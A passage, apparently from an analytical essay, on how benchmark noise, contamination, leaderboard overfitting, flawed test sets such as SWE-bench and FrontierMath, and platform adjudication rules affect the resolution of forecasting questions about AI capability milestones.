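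Adding test items reduces the effect of luck on a score. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so four times as many items halve it. But adding items doesn't correct for contamination if all of them have leaked. New items expose both contamination and tuning to the test, but a system with narrow skills can still do well on them, as Saxton and colleagues' best model did on new problems of familiar types.

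*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure can diverge from a goal. In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. The winner's curse is an example. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The objection is reasonable, because Charles Goodhart's 1975 statement concerned regularities that collapse once somebody uses them for control, whereas the noise is present before anyone uses the measure.

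In *extremal* Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not at extreme values. A high score on a school mathematics exam is good evidence that a person can add, but weaker evidence that a system trained on millions of generated problems can, because the system may rely on shallow tricks.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when somebody changes the measure, or something that feeds into it, in a way that breaks its link to the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher trains her pupils in test-taking skills. Their scores on two tests were correlated partly because of those skills, and after the training one score predicts the other less well. Training a model on a benchmark's format could weaken the correlation between benchmarks in the same way, which would make it harder for a council that has to infer performance on one benchmark from another.

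*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. A laboratory that wants publicity or investment may choose which scores to publish, and forecasters may interfere too. Gil repeats a story from the trader Avraham Eisenberg about a Polymarket question on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. The count was the difference between the account's totals at the start and end of the week, so deleted tweets lowered it. During a live stream, somebody tipped Soulja Boy a few hundred dollars and promised more if he deleted tweets. He did, and several people made over $10,000. Gil doesn't think such manipulation is common, but he expects more of it as the stakes rise and where traders can easily influence the result.

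The damage these mechanisms do depends heavily on rare, large gaps between the measure and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap's distribution. When large gaps are common enough, raising the measure can stop helping the goal or even harm it.

Even rare errors can inflate most records if they are large. If each of the 20 systems with a true accuracy of 66% has a 5% chance of contamination that adds 20 points to its score, the chance that at least one is contaminated is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A contaminated system will almost always have the best score, so nearly two thirds of records would come from contaminated systems, even though only one system in 20 is contaminated on average. A survey finding that contamination is rare therefore wouldn't show that the record is a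 reliable basis for resolving a question.

### Blum and Hardt's Ladder

Tuning against a hidden test is possible even if nobody leaks the answers, because each published score reveals a little about them. Blum and Hardt show this with an attack on a leaderboard for yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits many random lists of answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and then submits the majority answer for each item. Each list kept agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and taking the majority combines these small advantages into a higher score.

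In the experiment, the public leaderboard used 4,000 of the 12,000 labels. A rough calculation suggests that an attacker could reach a public score of about 61% with 1,000 random submissions. The final entry would still score about 50% on the other 8,000 labels, because the attacker would have learned nothing about the task.

The Ladder is a rule for publishing scores that limits this leak. If a participant's entry beats her best published score by more than a fixed margin, the host publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise, the host shows her previous best again. With a margin of one point, she can make only about 100 improvements however often she submits, so she learns very little from most attempts.

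For $k$ submissions and $n$ test items, Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows at most like $(\log(k)/n)^{1/3}$, while the attack can make an ordinary leaderboard's error grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the first expression by about 1.26 and the second by 10. They also give a version without a preset margin, which publishes a new score if it beats the old one by more than one standard error of the difference. This is a weak significance test, at roughly the 0.15 level, and they describe its use as mainly heuristic.

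Ordinary participants may overfit to the test far less than the attack does. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real entries in the photo competition, the ranking barely changed, because there had been little overfitting to prevent. They suggest that people are in effect already following the Ladder if they use a test only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats the last one.

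The Ladder suits AI milestones less well than contests. A host can run it only if no one else has the answers, but many benchmarks are public. The guarantee also weakens if one participant has several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company that submits several versions of a model under different names weakens the guarantee in much the same way.

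### Why another route can't help

Write $R$, $C$ and $Q$ for success on the report, counterfactual and equivalence routes. The three-route condition is then

$$Y=R\ \text{or}\ C\ \text{or}\ Q.$$

If an inflated score makes $R$ true, $Y$ is true whatever the council thinks. Adding a fourth or fifth route would not fix this, because each would only be another way for $Y$ to be true.

The equivalence route can make the inflation worse because it adds more chances for a lucky result. Suppose 20 systems take ten comparable benchmarks and the council accepts the best score on any of them at face value. The record is then the best of 200 results rather than 20. If the random errors are independent, the expected excess rises from about 1.9 to 2.7 standard deviations, or from about 9 points to 13 on 100-item tests.

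Blocking an inflated yes takes an "and". A confirmation clause, $K$, requires somebody to repeat a result before it counts, for instance on fresh tasks or by an independent tester:

$$Y=(R\ \text{and}\ K)\ \text{or}\ C\ \text{or}\ Q.$$

This clause protects only the report route. A similar clause can cover the equivalence route, where there is a real system to retest, but not the counterfactual route, which concerns a system that nobody has built. The counterfactual route could also let a rejected score back in, if the council treats a 70% that failed its confirmation as evidence that a competent laboratory could reach 70%. The criteria should specify how the council must treat failed confirmations, or give the council a veto over the whole condition.

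### What each veto costs

A stricter rule prevents some false yeses but also rejects some real successes. The table below uses the 100-item test with a threshold of 70%. The middle column gives the chance that at least one of 20 independent systems, each with a true accuracy of 66%, wrongly passes. The last column gives the chance that a single system with a true accuracy of 72% correctly passes.

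| Rule | Any of 20 systems at 66% passes | One system at 72% passes |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least 70 on one test | 99.5% | 71% |
| At least 77 (lower confidence bound of 70%) | 21% | 16% |
| At least 80 (margin of ten points) | 3% | 4% |
| At least 70, then at least 70 of 100 fresh items | 67% | 51% |
| At least 70, then at least 700 of 1,000 fresh items | 2% | 66% |

The simplest remedy is to add a margin, such as requiring 80% when the writer cares about 70%. But the right margin depends on how many systems people test, which nobody knows when the question opens. A ten-point margin rejects nearly every system at 72%, so if only a few laboratories try, the question will resolve much too late.

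*A lower confidence bound* requires a score high enough that the lower end of its confidence interval is at least 70%, so the margin shrinks as the test gets larger. Under a normal approximation, a one-sided 95% bound requires 77% on 100 items but only 72.4% on 1,000. However, the 95% applies to one system chosen in advance. With 20 systems, luck still produces a false yes about a fifth of the time. The bound also doesn't correct for contamination, since a model that has memorised the answers gets a high score with a narrow interval.

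*An independent rerun* tests the record holder again after its selection, so the second score wasn't picked for being high. If the rerun uses the same items, it removes only the luck from the system's own randomness and any errors or favourable choices in the developer's set-up. An easy draw of items or leaked answers will raise the second score just as much. The score may also fall because the tester uses a different harness, so the criteria need to specify whose harness counts.

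A weaker version of this remedy leaves all the testing to one outside organisation. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) counts only the scores for Humanity's Last Exam on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard. This excludes the developers' own best results. The exam has 2,500 questions on more than 100 subjects, and on a test of that size luck changes a score by only about one point. However, the question still uses the highest score among all the models the Center tests, and it depends on the Center continuing to test new ones.

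*Fresh tasks* guard against luck, tuning and leaked answers if the writers make them after the system is finished and there are enough of them. In the table, a second test of 100 items helps surprisingly little, because each of the 20 systems at 66% has about a one in 20 chance of passing both tests. A second test of 1,000 items works much better than any other rule shown. A clause should also limit each system to one attempt at confirmation, or developers can retry until they get lucky.

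New tasks cost money, and a score of 70% on them may not mean the same as 70% on the old ones. If the new tasks are hard enough to lower scores by three points, a system that would score 72% on the old tasks will tend to miss a 70% threshold on the new ones, even though it is just as capable. The testers could adjust for this by giving both sets to several older systems, but the adjustment would be wrong if those systems had seen the old answers.

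Cost would not have prevented the mathematics question from requiring new problems, because Saxton and colleagues generated theirs by computer. A clause could have required an unchanged system to score 70% on 1,000 newly generated problems, in one run by someone other than its developer. But if the new problems were of the same types, a system could still have passed using the shallow tricks that Saxton and colleagues' models relied on. Preventing this would have required other types of problems, and the question writers would have had to decide which types belong in a "high school mathematics exam".

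*Limiting submissions* reduces both luck and tuning. If only five systems at 66% take the test instead of 20, the chance of a false yes falls from 99.5% to 73%, which is still high. A limit on each laboratory doesn't restrict the number of laboratories, and no limit can be enforced on a public test that people can run in private. A limit can also block a real success if a software fault makes the first submission fail.

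*A council veto* is the only one of these that can deal with narrow success directly, because members can ask whether a system has the skill the question was about. But forecasters would again have to predict the judges, even after a question seemed certain to resolve yes. Gil describes a partial hedge from Augur, a decentralised prediction market, where traders could buy a contract that paid out if a question turned out to be invalid. A platform could likewise sell contracts on a veto, and people could use their price to see when a question might no longer be serving its purpose.

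Any of the confirmation steps can also finish after the deadline. If a laboratory reports 71% on 20 December and the retest takes until February, the criteria must specify whether a question about that year resolves yes. It seems best to use the date of the original report, as long as the confirmation arrives within a fixed period, because the system already had the capability in December.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a resolution source

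A question can also avoid relying on any single benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many of them into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted all the unknowns together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared without having taken the same test, as long as other models link their tests.

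A lucky or contaminated result on one benchmark affects such an index less than it affects that benchmark's own leaderboard. Developers can still inflate the index by optimising for many of its benchmarks at once, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this can make it overestimate some models. Developers may also publish only their best results, so Epoch adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get an ECI value.

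Epoch can reintroduce selection when it prepares the data. According to the news site Aigazine, the index now uses each model's best result across settings such as reasoning modes. If that is right, the index contains a small winner's curse even before anyone compares two models.

Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* is a play-money market that resolves using the index, with answers in bands five points wide. The rules address several of the problems above. They disallow automatically grading many outputs and keeping the best one where that would be an unfair advantage, and they allow scores to be adjusted or disqualified if contamination has raised them substantially. The forecaster Eli Lifland is the final judge, and he may include a model released in 2026 that Epoch evaluates only after the year ends.

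The new difficulty is that the index's past values can change. Epoch fits all the scores jointly, so new models and benchmarks can slightly shift the value of an old model whose own results are the same as before. To get convenient numbers, Epoch scales the results so that the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have values of 130 and 150:

$$\text{ECI}_m=130+20\,\frac{C_m-C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}}-C_{\text{Sonnet}}}.$$

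Models above GPT-5 lie outside the range between these two anchors, so any change in the gap between the anchors has a magnified effect on those models' scores. If a new fit lowers the estimate for GPT-5 enough to shrink the gap by 5%, a model at 170 moves to about 172, although nobody has learned anything new about it. Epoch also says it may revisit the anchors.

In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with an ECI of 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. A question asking whether any model would reach 161 could have resolved yes that month, and a later fit could then have lowered the model's score to 160. Manifold's rules use the official values at the end of the year. If the meaning of the values changes, the judge may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous.

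A one-point lead is also small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. In a table by Epoch AI, the four models that held the record from September 2024 to April 2025 have 90% intervals about three to five points wide, while the record has grown by about 14 points a year. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, was the first of the four with an estimate above 142, at 142.7, but its interval runs from 140.9 to 143.7. Requiring the lower end of the interval to pass 142 would delay this milestone by about three and a half months, to the end of March 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it.

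Researchers can avoid the revisions by freezing the data. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a pre-registered study of the models that academic papers evaluate, used a copy of Epoch's data from April 2026, so later fits couldn't alter its results. A frozen table of models isn't enough for a forecasting question, which needs values for models that don't exist yet. The question writer could instead freeze the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes, so that resolvers can calculate each new model's capability from those.

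Freezing the index would keep the scale fixed, but the benchmarks would gradually become too easy. Under the formula, a one-point error in a score changes the estimated capability nearly 13 times as much when the score is 98% as when it is 50%. The index would therefore become noisy at the top of its range, where records are set. Adding harder benchmarks would solve this but require a new fit.

Using the index also changes what people are forecasting. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability implied, and worse on a test that involves images. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. A system that mastered school mathematics and little else might therefore score low. This makes an ECI threshold a poor substitute for the mathematics question, though it may suit a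 question about general progress.

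## What fresh test sets and audits show about benchmark scores

The most direct way to check a benchmark score is to build a new test by the same method and give both tests to the same systems. If the systems score lower on the new test, their original scores may have been inflated, or the new items may be harder.

### ImageNet, rebuilt from its sources

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of two image recognition tests that researchers had competed on for almost ten years. The new ImageNet test had 10,000 photos from Flickr, the site that had supplied the originals, and paid online workers labelled them under the original instructions. The new CIFAR-10 test had 2,000 much smaller images, which two of the researchers labelled.

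Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. When it was allowed five guesses per photo, its accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two error rates into three parts. $L_S$ is a model's error rate on the old test, and $L_D$ is its error rate on an endless supply of images like those in the old test. $S'$ and $D'$ mean the same for the new test:

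$$L_S-L_{S'}=\underbrace{(L_S-L_D)}_{\text{overfitting}}+\underbrace{(L_D-L_{D'})}_{\text{difficulty}}+\underbrace{(L_{D'}-L_{S'})}_{\text{luck}}.$$

With 10,000 images, luck accounts for about one point of the drop at most. A single model's drop doesn't show how much of the rest comes from overfitting and how much from harder images, and only overfitting would mean that the published score was inflated.

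The team therefore compared many models. Researchers had developed the later ones after more rounds of tuning on the same test, so if overfitting were the cause, these should have dropped the most. They dropped less. On ImageNet, the scores lay close to the line

$$\text{new}=1.11\times\text{old}-20.2,$$

so a gain of one point on the old test went with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new test. The order of the models barely changed. The team could also reproduce the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of the new candidate images. Harder images are therefore the likelier explanation, though this comparison would miss any inflation that was the same for every model.

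These results make it hard to set the threshold in a confirmation clause. According to the formula, a model needs about 90% on the old test to get 80% on the new one. A clause that required 80% on both would have rejected every model the team tested, even though the progress on the old test was mostly real. The equivalent threshold on the new test would have been about 69%, but nobody could have known this before running existing models on both tests. The criteria would have to describe how to convert the threshold instead of fixing a number in advance.

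Questions about which model is best are also fragile. The model that led the old test came third on the new one, and the model that had come fourth came first, although both scored 72.2% after rounding.

### Overfitting on Kaggle

Kaggle contests allow a cleaner comparison. The organisers hold back data of the same kind and difficulty as the public leaderboard's, so a drop in score can only come from overfitting or luck. Also in 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and hidden scores in about a hundred contests. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), they found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper in favour of such contests, adds that the public ranking was a remarkably good guide to the hidden one, even in contests with thousands of teams.

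Tuning can be harmful. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined a common procedure in which a program tries many settings for a learning algorithm and keeps whichever scores best on a validation set. About 40% of the runs showed at least some overtuning. The paper also cites theoretical results that overfitting to a reused test is harder when each item has many possible answers. That may be one reason Blum and Hardt's attack on yes-or-no labels is a poor guide to what happened on ImageNet.

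If a test's answers are secret, a question writer probably needs only a small allowance for repeated submissions. We can't assume the same for public tests, because developers train language models on text from the internet, where the answers to many benchmarks are available, whereas Kaggle's participants couldn't train on the hidden answers. Contamination can also make a threshold question resolve incorrectly even if it doesn't change the models' ranking. If it adds five points to every model's score, a question about reaching 70% resolves yes when the best model would have scored 65% without contamination.

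### A fresh copy of a school arithmetic test

GSM8k is a public set of word problems that need only basic arithmetic. To find out how much contamination had inflated scores on it, Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write a new version, GSM1k, without help from language models (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). They started with 2,108 problems and discarded those on which a second person got a different answer. After a further quality review, they removed more problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k, which left 1,205 problems.

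They also checked that the new problems weren't harder. When people tried to pick the one new problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. Fourteen people had 15 minutes for each test and solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones. Two language models too old to have trained on GSM8k did about as well on the new problems as on the old ones.

A large drop on GSM1k is therefore good evidence of an inflated score. The largest drops were 8 points, and nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to drop more, which suggests they had partly memorised it. But this relationship accounted for only about a third of the variation.

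The leading models' scores at the time dropped little or not at all on the new problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a strong enough model can solve new problems even if it saw the old ones in training. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and that Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. Even the overfitted models had some real ability. Phi-2's score dropped by six points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

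An error of eight points can easily decide a threshold question, so it matters which models are eligible. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard scored much lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that their GSM8k scores came mainly from gaming the benchmark. If a question accepts any model, one such model could resolve it, even if most scores are sound. In 2024, a question writer could have avoided much of this risk by accepting only models from the leading developers, but that would have excluded any real breakthrough by someone else.

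The good result for leading models may not hold on other tests. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Srivastava and others, who turned benchmark problems into templates so that a computer could insert new numbers each time. The results suggested substantial contamination on MATH, even for leading models. Templates make it easy to generate new problems, but these cover only a small part of the subject because only the numbers change.

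Fresh test sets also stop being fresh once they are public. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to release it by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. A forecasting question with a later deadline would have needed another source of fresh problems.

### Problems held back from a developer

For more recent models, the closest comparison is between the shared and held-out parts of FrontierMath. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to most of it, but Epoch AI withholds the solutions to 53 of the 290 private problems in the main set, Tiers 1–3. In the harder set, Tier 4, it withholds both the problems and the solutions for 20 of the 48 private problems. If OpenAI's models benefited from the company's access, they should do worse on the held-out problems.

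Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones. On Tier 4, it did better on the held-out problems, solving 55% of them and 25% of the others. Neither difference is statistically significant. The standard error of the difference on Tiers 1–3 is about 7.6 points, so this comparison would usually fail to detect inflation of eight points, the size of the largest drop on GSM1k.

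GPT-5 Pro, an earlier model, also did relatively well on held-out problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them among the 20 held out. This is mild evidence against contamination on Tier 4, but 20 problems are too few for a confirmation clause. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro would have passed a 50% threshold on the held-out problems, although it scored only 38% on the whole tier.

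Holding back solutions also doesn't help if a useful result is already in the literature. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author didn't know about the preprint. Epoch allows models to look up papers, so this wasn't cheating, but the solution is weaker evidence of mathematical skill than the author intended.

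Newly written research problems have a different weakness, because somebody has to judge the answers. One team collected such problems from mathematicians in many fields, tested AI systems on them, and brought expert graders to Harvard for two days. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, a proof counted as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix. Some answers fell so close to this line that the final scores were slightly uncertain. The experts' grading would not have settled a forecasting question whose threshold fell within that uncertainty.

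### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Because users write the prompts, the test is always partly new, but developers can still select favourable scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could privately test several variants of a model before release and retract scores. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

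If 27 variants are equally good, the best of their scores will be about two standard deviations too high on average. In practice the variants will differ in quality, so choosing the best one is partly ordinary product development. If the operator ranks a released model only on votes cast after its release, the luck that helped it win the private comparison doesn't affect its ranking. This is a reasonable defence of private testing, but it doesn't address the unequal access to data that Singh and colleagues also criticise.

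"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates that Google had received 19.2% of all Chatbot Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. A developer can use such data to train a model on the kinds of prompts Arena users write and the answers they like. The paper also estimates that even limited additional data could raise performance on ArenaHard, a test drawn from Arena prompts, by up to 112% in relative terms, which would turn a win rate of 20% into about 42%. New votes don't correct for this, because the new voters are likely to have similar tastes.

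None of this makes the answer wrong if the question is only which company will lead the Arena on a given date, because the ranking is what is being forecast. It matters more if the writer uses a fixed Arena rating as a sign of general ability. In that case, the criteria should either require the developer to disclose how many variants it tested or count only votes cast after release, because outsiders otherwise can't know whether a record is the best of two scores or of 27.

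### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

All these comparisons assume that the tests mark answers correctly, but this isn't always true of SWE-bench Verified. In each task, a model gets a description of a real software problem from an open-source project and has to change the code to fix it. The model succeeds if its change passes hidden tests. For the 2024 release, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and kept 500.

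The record score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that the task description didn't mention. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

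The audited tasks weren't a random sample, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the 500. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362, which o3 solved consistently, so the audit was unlikely to find tests that were too easy to pass.

Tests that reject correct code understate a model's skill. If no model could pass any of the 82 flawed tasks without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. A question with a threshold of 85% would then resolve no, however good models became at programming.

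However, contamination can get a model past this ceiling. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the task didn't mention, and in its reasoning the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced it. To score 85%, a model would have to pass 425 tasks, including at least seven of the 82 flawed ones, so a yes resolution would partly reflect memory or lucky guesses.

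To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the official fix or details of the description word for word. GPT-5 knew the official fixes, so OpenAI checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in the strongest examples. The experiment is good evidence that the models had seen some of the benchmark in training, but it doesn't measure how many points this added to their scores.

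OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and concluded that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real-world programming. The audit supports this conclusion more strongly for small gains near the ceiling than for the earlier rise to about 75%, because models could in principle have reached that score by solving only sound tasks.

A model's published total isn't enough to work out its score on the unflawed tasks. Suppose a model passes 404 of the 500 tasks, or about 81%. If none of those 404 are among the 82 flawed tasks, it passed 97% of the other 418. If 31 of them are, it passed 373 of the 418, or 89%. A question with a 90% threshold could therefore resolve either way.

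### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken. AI agents then examined these under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers reviewed each one separately. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

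Many of the tests were again too strict, but some were too lax and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers picked lax tests as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. If a model submitted incomplete fixes for all the tasks in the engineers' count and passed, its score would be about nine percentage points too high.

The record score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but only 531 tasks were sound by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers'. So at least 56 passes by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers', came from broken tasks. Some may have been good solutions to badly described tasks, and others may have been incomplete fixes that the tests failed to catch.

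A question with a threshold of 80% would have resolved yes with only two passes to spare. It would also have been hard to protect by naming a fallback source in advance. A question writer who followed OpenAI's February advice and named SWE-bench Pro as the fallback for SWE-bench Verified would have had no recommended test about five months later.

### FrontierMath's change of version

Earlier estimates of FrontierMath's error rate were much too low. Epoch AI conducted second reviews of a random sample and found that about one problem in 20 needed correcting. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put the known uncorrected errors at 2% and assumed a cautious 10%. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

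According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the 12 June version of FrontierMath corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed five from Tiers 1–3 and seven from Tier 4. The final share of problems corrected or removed was therefore 42% (147 of the original 350).

Many of these errors probably made models look less capable than they were. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the models ranked similarly on the new version but all scored higher, with Claude Fable 5 leading at 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. As of October 2025, 43% of the problems had not been solved by any model, which is close to the share later found to have errors. The two groups may not match, because some models may have given the expected answer to a flawed problem. Still, some problems probably looked too hard for AI because of their errors.

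Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old version of Tier 4 and 72.5% on the corrected version. The consultancy, which took these figures from secondary sources, attributes most of the rise to the correction.

This is possible only under very favourable assumptions. A score of 35% on the old version means 17 of the 48 private problems. If the model still solved all 17, none of them were among the seven removed, and it also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have 29 out of 41, or 71%. Luck or a change in the set-up probably contributed as well, since GPT-5 Pro had already solved different problems in each of its two runs.

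Whatever the exact causes, GPT-5.5's old score on Tier 4 was far below 50% and its new one is comfortably above, so a question about reaching 50% would have resolved without any change in the model. A new benchmark version can also distort the trends people use to set thresholds. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* contrasts the new scores with one below 10% for Opus 4.5 in early 2026, before the correction. Some of that apparent progress probably came from the new answer key.

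Specifying the old version wouldn't have fixed everything either, because Epoch had already changed it several times. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows that the token budget (the amount of text a model may process) increased tenfold in November 2025. On 23 January 2026, Epoch revised scores for two faulty Tier 4 problems. GPT-5.2 Pro got both right after the corrections, which could have raised its score on the 48 problems by up to 4.2 percentage points. A question with a threshold in that range could have resolved no on 22 January and yes on 24 January.

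### Scores on a discredited test

Lagerros and Goldhaber's report route applies the word "credible" to the report, not the test. An accurate report of a 70% score therefore meets the condition even if the test is flawed and the organisation that made it has since disowned it. A council might want to rule otherwise, but forecasters who relied on the wording could reasonably object. The criteria need a separate rule for tests that lose their credibility.

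A forecasting question also needs to specify the benchmark version. Using the version that was current when the question opened keeps the threshold's original meaning, including the benchmark's errors, but developers may stop running it. Using the latest version makes new scores easier to find but can suddenly make the threshold easier or harder to reach. A compromise is to count only problems that are the same in both versions. For FrontierMath, this leaves 172 problems in Tiers 1–3, where a score near 50% has a standard deviation of about 3.8 percentage points, and only 31 in Tier 4, where the standard deviation rises to about nine points.

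The equivalence route helps when a correction makes a test fairer. A council could decide what score on the new FrontierMath is as impressive as 50% on the old one, ideally after comparing several models' results on both. This protects against a question wrongly resolving no because of a bad answer key. It doesn't help when a test is contaminated or accepts incomplete work, because the question may already have wrongly resolved yes through the report route.

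A question could accept scores reported before the maker withdraws a test and require confirmation on unpublished tasks for later ones. Under that rule, the 80.9% score on SWE-bench Verified would have resolved a question with an 80% threshold, because it came before OpenAI's announcement of 23 February 2026. A score of 85% reported in May would have needed confirmation. The rule would accept some inflated early scores, but forecasters would know on the day of the report whether the question had resolved.

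## Who decides on forecasting platforms, and how their decisions have held up

Someone has to apply any rule for discredited tests. If a laboratory reports 85% on a test that its maker has withdrawn, for example, someone must decide whether the confirmation on new tasks was good enough. Metaculus assigns that decision to its staff, Kalshi rules on its contracts in-house, and Manifold leaves it to whoever wrote the question. Polymarket sends disputes to holders of a cryptocurrency token, most of whom are anonymous.

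David Manheim's list of methods for settling a question runs roughly from rigid wording to outside authority. The table applies them to an invented question about whether any system will score at least 70% on a benchmark this year. The benchmark's maker shuts it down in October, when the record is 68%, and in December a laboratory scores 74% on the replacement.

| Method | How the question resolves |
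|---|---|
| Rigid wording | No, because the last score on the original test was 68% |
| A written rule for every case | By the rule for closures, for example yes if 74% converts to at least 70% on the old test |
| No ruling | Nobody gets a score |
| A probability | For example, 60% yes |
| Outside advice on unclear cases | As independent people decide once the problem has appeared |
| Experts from the start | As the experts decide, and forecasters knew all along that they were predicting this |

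When a question about AI is worded rigidly, forecasters can end up predicting whether the benchmark will close instead. With the methods near the bottom, they again have to predict how the judges will decide. Most platforms mix several methods.

### How Metaculus reads its criteria

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and, for fairness, follows the written text wherever it can. If two careful forecasters reasonably read a question in different ways, one will probably get a bad score through no fault of her own, and the crowd's forecast will mix answers to two different questions.

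Manheim describes a contest question about a "Democratic majority" in the US Senate after the 2020 election. The parties tied, and the Democrats controlled the chamber through the vice president's tie-breaking vote, which many people would informally call a majority. The criteria required 51 seats, so the question resolved no. The contest's rules provided for advice from at least three independent people who didn't know the participants' identities, but this didn't change the ruling.

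A question's resolution criteria override its background text when the two conflict. A comment presumably carries even less weight than the background text, so a forecaster on the MATH question who had missed the comment excluding calculators would have had good grounds to object.

When the criteria give no answer, Metaculus can close a question without scoring anybody. It resolves the question as Ambiguous if the facts are unclear, for example because reports conflict. It annuls the question if the facts are clear but the criteria didn't cover what happened or an unstated assumption turned out to be false. Until April 2023, it called both cases Ambiguous.

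For a benchmark, the facts would be unclear if two testers reported 68% and 72% for the same system and nobody could tell which had used the right harness. If the maker replaced a third of the problems halfway through the year, the facts would be clear, but the question would have relied on the test staying the same. Metaculus gives a similar example of an unstated assumption, that a data source will keep using the same methodology.

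Dropping a question can distort the forecasts on it. A forecaster who expects this should report the chance of a yes among the cases that count. Let $p$ be her probability that a system reaches the milestone. Let $a$ be the chance that Metaculus drops the question if a system does, and $b$ the chance if none does. Her best report is

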